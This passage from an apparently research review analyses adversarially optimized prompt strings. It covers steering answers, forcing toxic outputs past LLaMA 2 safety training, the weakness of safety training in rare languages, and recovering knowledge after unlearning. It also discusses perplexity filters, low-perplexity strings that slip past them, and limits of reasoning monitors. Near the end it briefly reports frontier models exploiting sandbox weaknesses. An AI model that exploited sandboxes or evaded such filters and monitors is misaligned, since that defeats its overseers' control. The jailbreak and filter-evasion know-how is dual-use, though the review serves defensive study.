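| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.91% | 34.12% | 37.70% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.40% | 58.13% | 57.77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.07% | 67.99% | 73.24% |

The unrelated instructions clearly beat both PromptWizard and the best general prompt only on the largest model. On the two smallest models, they did better than PromptWizard but slightly worse than the best general prompt.

These instructions are unrelated to the task in subject, but they still guide the model by calling for a direct answer in a fixed format. The model that wrote them had been asked to "subtly induce a disciplined response style". Format alone can greatly affect accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B scored 14% with instructions found on medical multiple-choice questions and 85% with instructions found on a different mathematics benchmark, probably because the medical instructions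 required the letter of an option. On the same school problems, the 27-billion-parameter model scored only 47% to 83% with the general prompts. That is suspiciously low for a model of its size and suggests that many of its answers were incomplete or in the wrong format.

In a story-reasoning test with the smallest model, accuracy was close to chance when the instructions specified only the format, and it rose when they also specified a duty, a tone of voice and a role. Batorski and colleagues report that the instructions resemble the task descriptions no more than random unrelated text does. But their measure compares the overall content of two texts, so it could easily miss advice about how to answer.

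They also used such instructions to push answers in a chosen direction. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B picked the first option 99% to nearly 100% of the time after these instructions, compared with 89% to 92% after a plain command to pick it. But the model that wrote the instructions had received suggestions such as "the initial path is the only path". Instructions of that kind are thinly disguised commands, so their success is unsurprising.

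The results for numbers were weaker. With the smallest model, unrelated instructions led to even answers 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a plain command. With the largest model, the rates were 69% and 90%. The comparison includes no neutral instruction, and many answers would be even anyway, so it is unclear how much the unrelated instructions steered the model. For prime numbers and numbers below 10, plain commands worked far better than unrelated instructions on the largest model.

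These instructions were all readable. In a separate test, Batorski and colleagues made 65% to 90% of each instruction gibberish, leaving only short English phrases about answering and format. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with the gibberish and 54.4% with the readable instructions. When the goal was to make the model choose the first option, the gibberish worked only 57% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the readable instructions.

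Batorski and colleagues conclude that structural constraints alone can change a model's behaviour. However, the remaining English phrases would explain the accuracy even if the gibberish contributed nothing, and testing those phrases on their own would have settled this. The drop for the first option also makes sense, because turning the instruction into gibberish removed the hints about coming first.

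### Whether small effects could explain optimized strings

Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that text designed to manipulate models works in part through weak effects that add up, and they mention evil twins as a related case. They did not test optimized strings, and they have no explanation for how a model combines the effects.

The idea fits several results about optimized strings. If every token in a string slightly raises or lowers the score of every possible output token, a search can combine tokens with no obvious relation to the target to produce it. Longer strings should succeed more often because more tokens contribute, and longer targets should be harder because the same tokens have to raise the scores of more words at once. Both are true, although other explanations could also account for them.

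Even small, separate effects could make a string fragile. Suppose that removing one token from the string has an independent 10% chance, at each of 15 target tokens, of making another token more likely than the target. The chance that at least one target token changes is then 79%. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, removing a single token broke over 70% of the strings.

The damage that shuffling does to optimized strings is harder to explain as a sum of small effects. A sum can let each token's effect depend on its position, as in the lists of animals, but it can't account for tokens that work only side by side. If small effects do add up in optimized strings, they may come from groups of tokens rather than single tokens.

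The amount of control also differs greatly. Choosing between two answers takes one bit of information, while specifying a 20-token sentence takes around 80 bits. Each token in that sentence must also score higher than tens of thousands of alternatives. Optimized strings are far more unusual than the extreme lists of animals, and a sum that works for typical strings may not work for them.

The exact measurement used on lists of animals would also work on a ten-token string with a harmless target. Researchers could keep each token or replace it with an unrelated one, which again gives 1,024 versions, and record the log-probability of every target token, not just whether the whole sentence appeared. If the tokens' separate effects accounted for nearly 90% of the variation, the sum of small effects would be a good explanation of how the string works. If interactions accounted for most of it,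 the string would depend on particular combinations of tokens. Tests that change one token at a time can't distinguish these cases, because an interaction shows only when two or more tokens change together.

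## Texts that a model was trained to refuse or forget

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and they sometimes retrain a model to forget part of what it learned. Both kinds of training use readable examples. The model may learn to avoid the unwanted text in general, or only after prompts that resemble the examples. Meaningless strings help researchers tell which it learned, because they resemble almost nothing in the examples.

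### Toxic and harmless targets

Cherepanova and Zou used 200 toxic sentences, including threats, profanity and discriminatory remarks, in addition to their 600 harmless ones. On all four models, their search succeeded more often for the toxic sentences than for any kind of harmless sentence. The table compares the toxic sentences with the Wikipedia sentences, which came closest, first by exact match and then by the looser measure that accepts replies very similar in meaning.

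| Model | Toxic, exact | Wikipedia, exact | Toxic, similar | Wikipedia, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 83% | 80% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 42% | 30% | 44% | 33% |

Cherepanova and Zou infer that safety training may not cover out-of-distribution prompts, because they found toxic sentences no harder to produce than harmless ones.

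Under the looser measure, the toxic sentences' lead over Wikipedia sentences shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3 on the smaller Vicuna model, and Wikipedia sentences score higher on the larger one. For LLaMA 2, most of the lead remains. Wikipedia sentences are full of names and dates that a model can get slightly wrong, so part of the toxic sentences' lead probably comes from their plainer wording.

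The toxic sentences may also have been easier to produce because the models could predict them better. The toxic and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity of the four collections, and Cherepanova and Zou argue that texts with low perplexity are easier to produce. If so, the search might have succeeded even more often before the safety training, and the training could have made toxic sentences harder to produce without making them harder than emails.

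The comparison with plain requests is better evidence for the inference. When the prompt asked LLaMA2-7B to repeat a sentence, the toxic sentences had the highest conditional perplexity of the four collections, at 12.2, compared with 6.7 for Wikipedia. After optimized strings they had the lowest, at 1.6, compared with 1.8 for Wikipedia. The larger LLaMA 2 showed the same reversal. The predictability of the toxic sentences doesn't explain this on its own, because it should make them likely after both kinds of prompt. Vicuna was about as likely to repeat toxic sentences as emails when asked plainly, so the strings had little resistance to overcome in that model.

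However, an optimized string differs from a plain request in two ways. It is unlike the training data, and a search selected it because it worked. A readable prompt might work just as well after an equally long search. The reversal therefore shows that LLaMA 2's safety training can fail against a search, but not that it fails on unfamiliar input in general. Random strings that nobody selected usually get a request for clarification.

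Rando and Vaiter (2026) found in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* that meaningless strings can also lead several small open models to produce harmful replies, but searching for them takes more effort than it does with meaningful prompts. A string's unfamiliarity therefore doesn't seem to make the search easier, although a string without a readable request also has to determine the subject of the reply.

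A matched comparison could settle the question. Researchers would pair each toxic sentence with a harmless one of the same length and perplexity, then run the same search on the model before and after its safety training. They should measure perplexity on the earlier version, because safety training may make toxic sentences less likely, and matching on the later version would hide that effect.

Suppose the search succeeded for 70% of both toxic and harmless sentences before the training. If it succeeded for 50% of both afterwards, the training would have given no special protection against toxic sentences. If it succeeded for 50% of the harmless sentences but only 20% of the toxic ones, the training's protection against toxic sentences would have extended to meaningless strings.

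### Languages that safety training rarely covers

Languages that are rare in the training data allow a more direct test, because researchers don't have to search for unfamiliar text. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 such languages. On average, 21.9% to 44.4% of the harmful requests that received a safe reply in English received an unsafe one in translation.

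The exact figures are uncertain. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone estimated the same quantity in different ways, and garbled translations may partly explain why some language families did worse on most models. But the averages are all well above zero and below half, which suggests the training only partly carries over to these languages.

Some models do much better on a related task, checking whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Models used for this are called *guards*. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports a test that changed only the language of the user's request, so any change in the verdict came from the language. The verdicts of small guards changed more as the language became rarer, and those of models built specifically as guards changed the most. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change significantly in any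 language.

Safety judgements can therefore extend to rare languages, at least in strong models. This is only indirect evidence about meaningless strings, because a request in Amharic has a meaning that the models can work out, and they have read at least some Amharic.

### Training a model to forget Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrained the chat version of LLaMA2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. The retrained model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball". Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that some knowledge of the books still leaked, but compared it to what a reader could learn from Wikipedia.

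Cherepanova and Zou compiled 60 sentences about the books, some from Wikipedia, and searched for strings that would make each version of the model write them.

| Model | Exact-match rate | Average perplexity of the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA2-7B | 66% | 3.19 |
| Retrained to forget | 36% | 4.28 |

The perplexities are probably logarithms, like others in the same paper. If so, the actual perplexities are about 24 and 72, so the retrained model was three times as uncertain at each token. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that the retraining made the content harder to produce but did not fully prevent it.

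The fall from about 40 successes to 22 is too large to be luck. But the retrained model was not tested on sentences about other subjects. If its success rate also fell for those, the retraining may have made the model harder to steer in general, not just towards Harry Potter.

### Whether writing a sentence shows that a model knows it

The retrained model wrote more than a third of the sentences. It may have retained them, but the strings could also have supplied the content, because the search used each sentence as its target. At the retrained model's average perplexity, a 15-token sentence takes about 93 bits to specify, and a 20-token string can hold up to 299 bits.

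Suitable inputs can also make a model write text it cannot have learned. For example, Jiang and Haghtalab used freely chosen lists of numbers to get GPT-2 to write sentences from 2025 news. With typed strings, the original LLaMA2-7B wrote 20% to 40% of the harmless sentences, depending on their kind, though it had probably not memorised most of them. The 36% for Harry Potter after retraining is within this range. Many of the Harry Potter targets are also very short, such as "Defence Against the Dark Arts", and short targets are easier to produce whatever their subject.

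Some of the 60 sentences are false. One gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy, but in the books her cat is ginger and called Crookshanks. Another has Harry catching his first snitch in his fifth year at school instead of his first. A model that writes these sentences is not recalling the books. Cherepanova and Zou give only a combined success rate for the true and false sentences. Separate rates would have helped to show whether knowledge of the books made a difference.

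A better test is to search for strings without using the correct answers. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with the same two versions of the model and got correct answers to 57% of their Harry Potter questions from the original and 50% from the retrained one. The strings could not have supplied these answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the retraining.

They also compared the probabilities of true and false answers. Retraining made the true answers less likely, but they remained more likely than the false ones. This test requires no search. A result for a single question would be weak evidence, because an answer can be more likely just because of its wording. But if true answers are consistently more likely across questions, that is hard to explain unless the model still has some knowledge.

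Ordinary questions gave a similar result. According to *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), the retrained model scored 77% lower than the original on a measure of how well it continued Harry Potter text, but answered trivia questions about as well as the original. The retraining had dealt with continuing text, and readable questions were enough to show that its effect did not extend to answering them, without any meaningless string.

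Researchers could test what the strings themselves contribute by repeating Cherepanova and Zou's search on a model that was never trained on the books. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), a later study of forgetting, uses such a model, ICLM-7B, for comparison. If the search also made that model write about a third of the sentences, the 36% would not be evidence that the retrained model had any remaining knowledge of the books. If the search succeeded much less often, and the two models were equally easy to steer towards other subjects, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the retrained model's knowledge contributed.

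### Detecting the strings by their perplexity

Optimized strings are about as improbable as random tokens, so a service can look for them by measuring the perplexity of each prompt before the model replies. A filter that averages over a long prompt can miss a short string. If a 20-token string with a perplexity of 120,000 appears alongside 480 tokens of normal text with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 28. A filter that checks a few tokens at a time would still find a stretch with a perplexity of around 120,000.

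Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Both caught every optimized prompt from the standard search, but filtering also flagged about one in ten normal instructions. If one prompt in 10,000 contained an optimized string, a filter with that error rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each string it caught. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas (2023) also found a high rate of false alarms when a filter relied on perplexity alone.

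*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity. Text in a language that the model has rarely seen probably does too. A strict perplexity filter would therefore mostly inconvenience programmers and speakers of rare languages. A more lenient threshold for those languages would reduce false alarms, but it would weaken the filter where safety training also seems weaker. A service could reduce the inconvenience by sending flagged prompts to a second check instead of refusing them.

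The Gemini report also found that the perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested the filter on 3,000 records of fluent prompts. It flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 had drawn a harmful reply. The paper attributes this to using the filter for the wrong purpose, since the filter's designers had said that it would not catch prompts written by people.

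Someone who knows about the filter can search for strings with lower perplexity. Jain and colleagues found that such strings can pass, especially if the filter averages over the whole prompt, but that this search succeeds less often than one that ignores perplexity.

Other defences rely on the strings' fragility. The survey describes methods that delete or randomly change parts of a prompt, which breaks most optimized strings but leaves the meaning of ordinary sentences mostly intact. These methods can also damage legitimate input. For example, removing all punctuation, as Cherepanova and Zou suggest, would make most program code unusable.

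### Safeguards that do not depend on language

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that safeguards should not rely only on reading a model's language. A model computes with lists of numbers, and converting text to numbers at the input and back to text at the output loses information. The model's words, or the words researchers use to label its internal features, may therefore misrepresent what it is computing. Mickens calls this "linguistic illegibility" and considers it unavoidable in models of this kind.

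If that is right, three common safeguards can never be completely reliable: monitoring a model's written reasoning, having the model criticise its own output, and looking inside it for features that can be described in words. Mickens therefore wants to back up these language-based checks with isolation measures that work whatever the model writes. One is taint tracking, in which a program marks all data from the model, follows them through the computer system, and keeps them out of places the operator has put off limits. For example, an email assistant could draft a message, but nothing it wrote could change the list of recipients. Mickens also recommends stronger separation between the model and the rest of the computer, and outside audits of how operators have set it up. He argues that such measures would have limited recent cases in which frontier models exploited weaknesses in their sandboxes,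 the closed environments meant to contain them.

The argument is mainly about what models write and what researchers find inside them, but optimized strings raise a similar problem with inputs, because a person who reads such a string usually can't predict the reply. Antoun and colleagues' work on implanted triggers also supports the concern about internal features, since some features detected a trigger very reliably but had little effect on the model's response to it.

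Isolation can stop a model from changing a file or sending a message, but only a check on the content can catch harmful text that the model is supposed to show to a user, such as a threat in a chat window.

An imperfect check can also be useful. A perplexity filter takes little compute and catches most unreadable strings. The attacks it misses are mostly readable, and safety training and guard models handle readable text better than noise. For agents that can act on a computer system, isolation can limit the damage from attacks that pass every language-based check.
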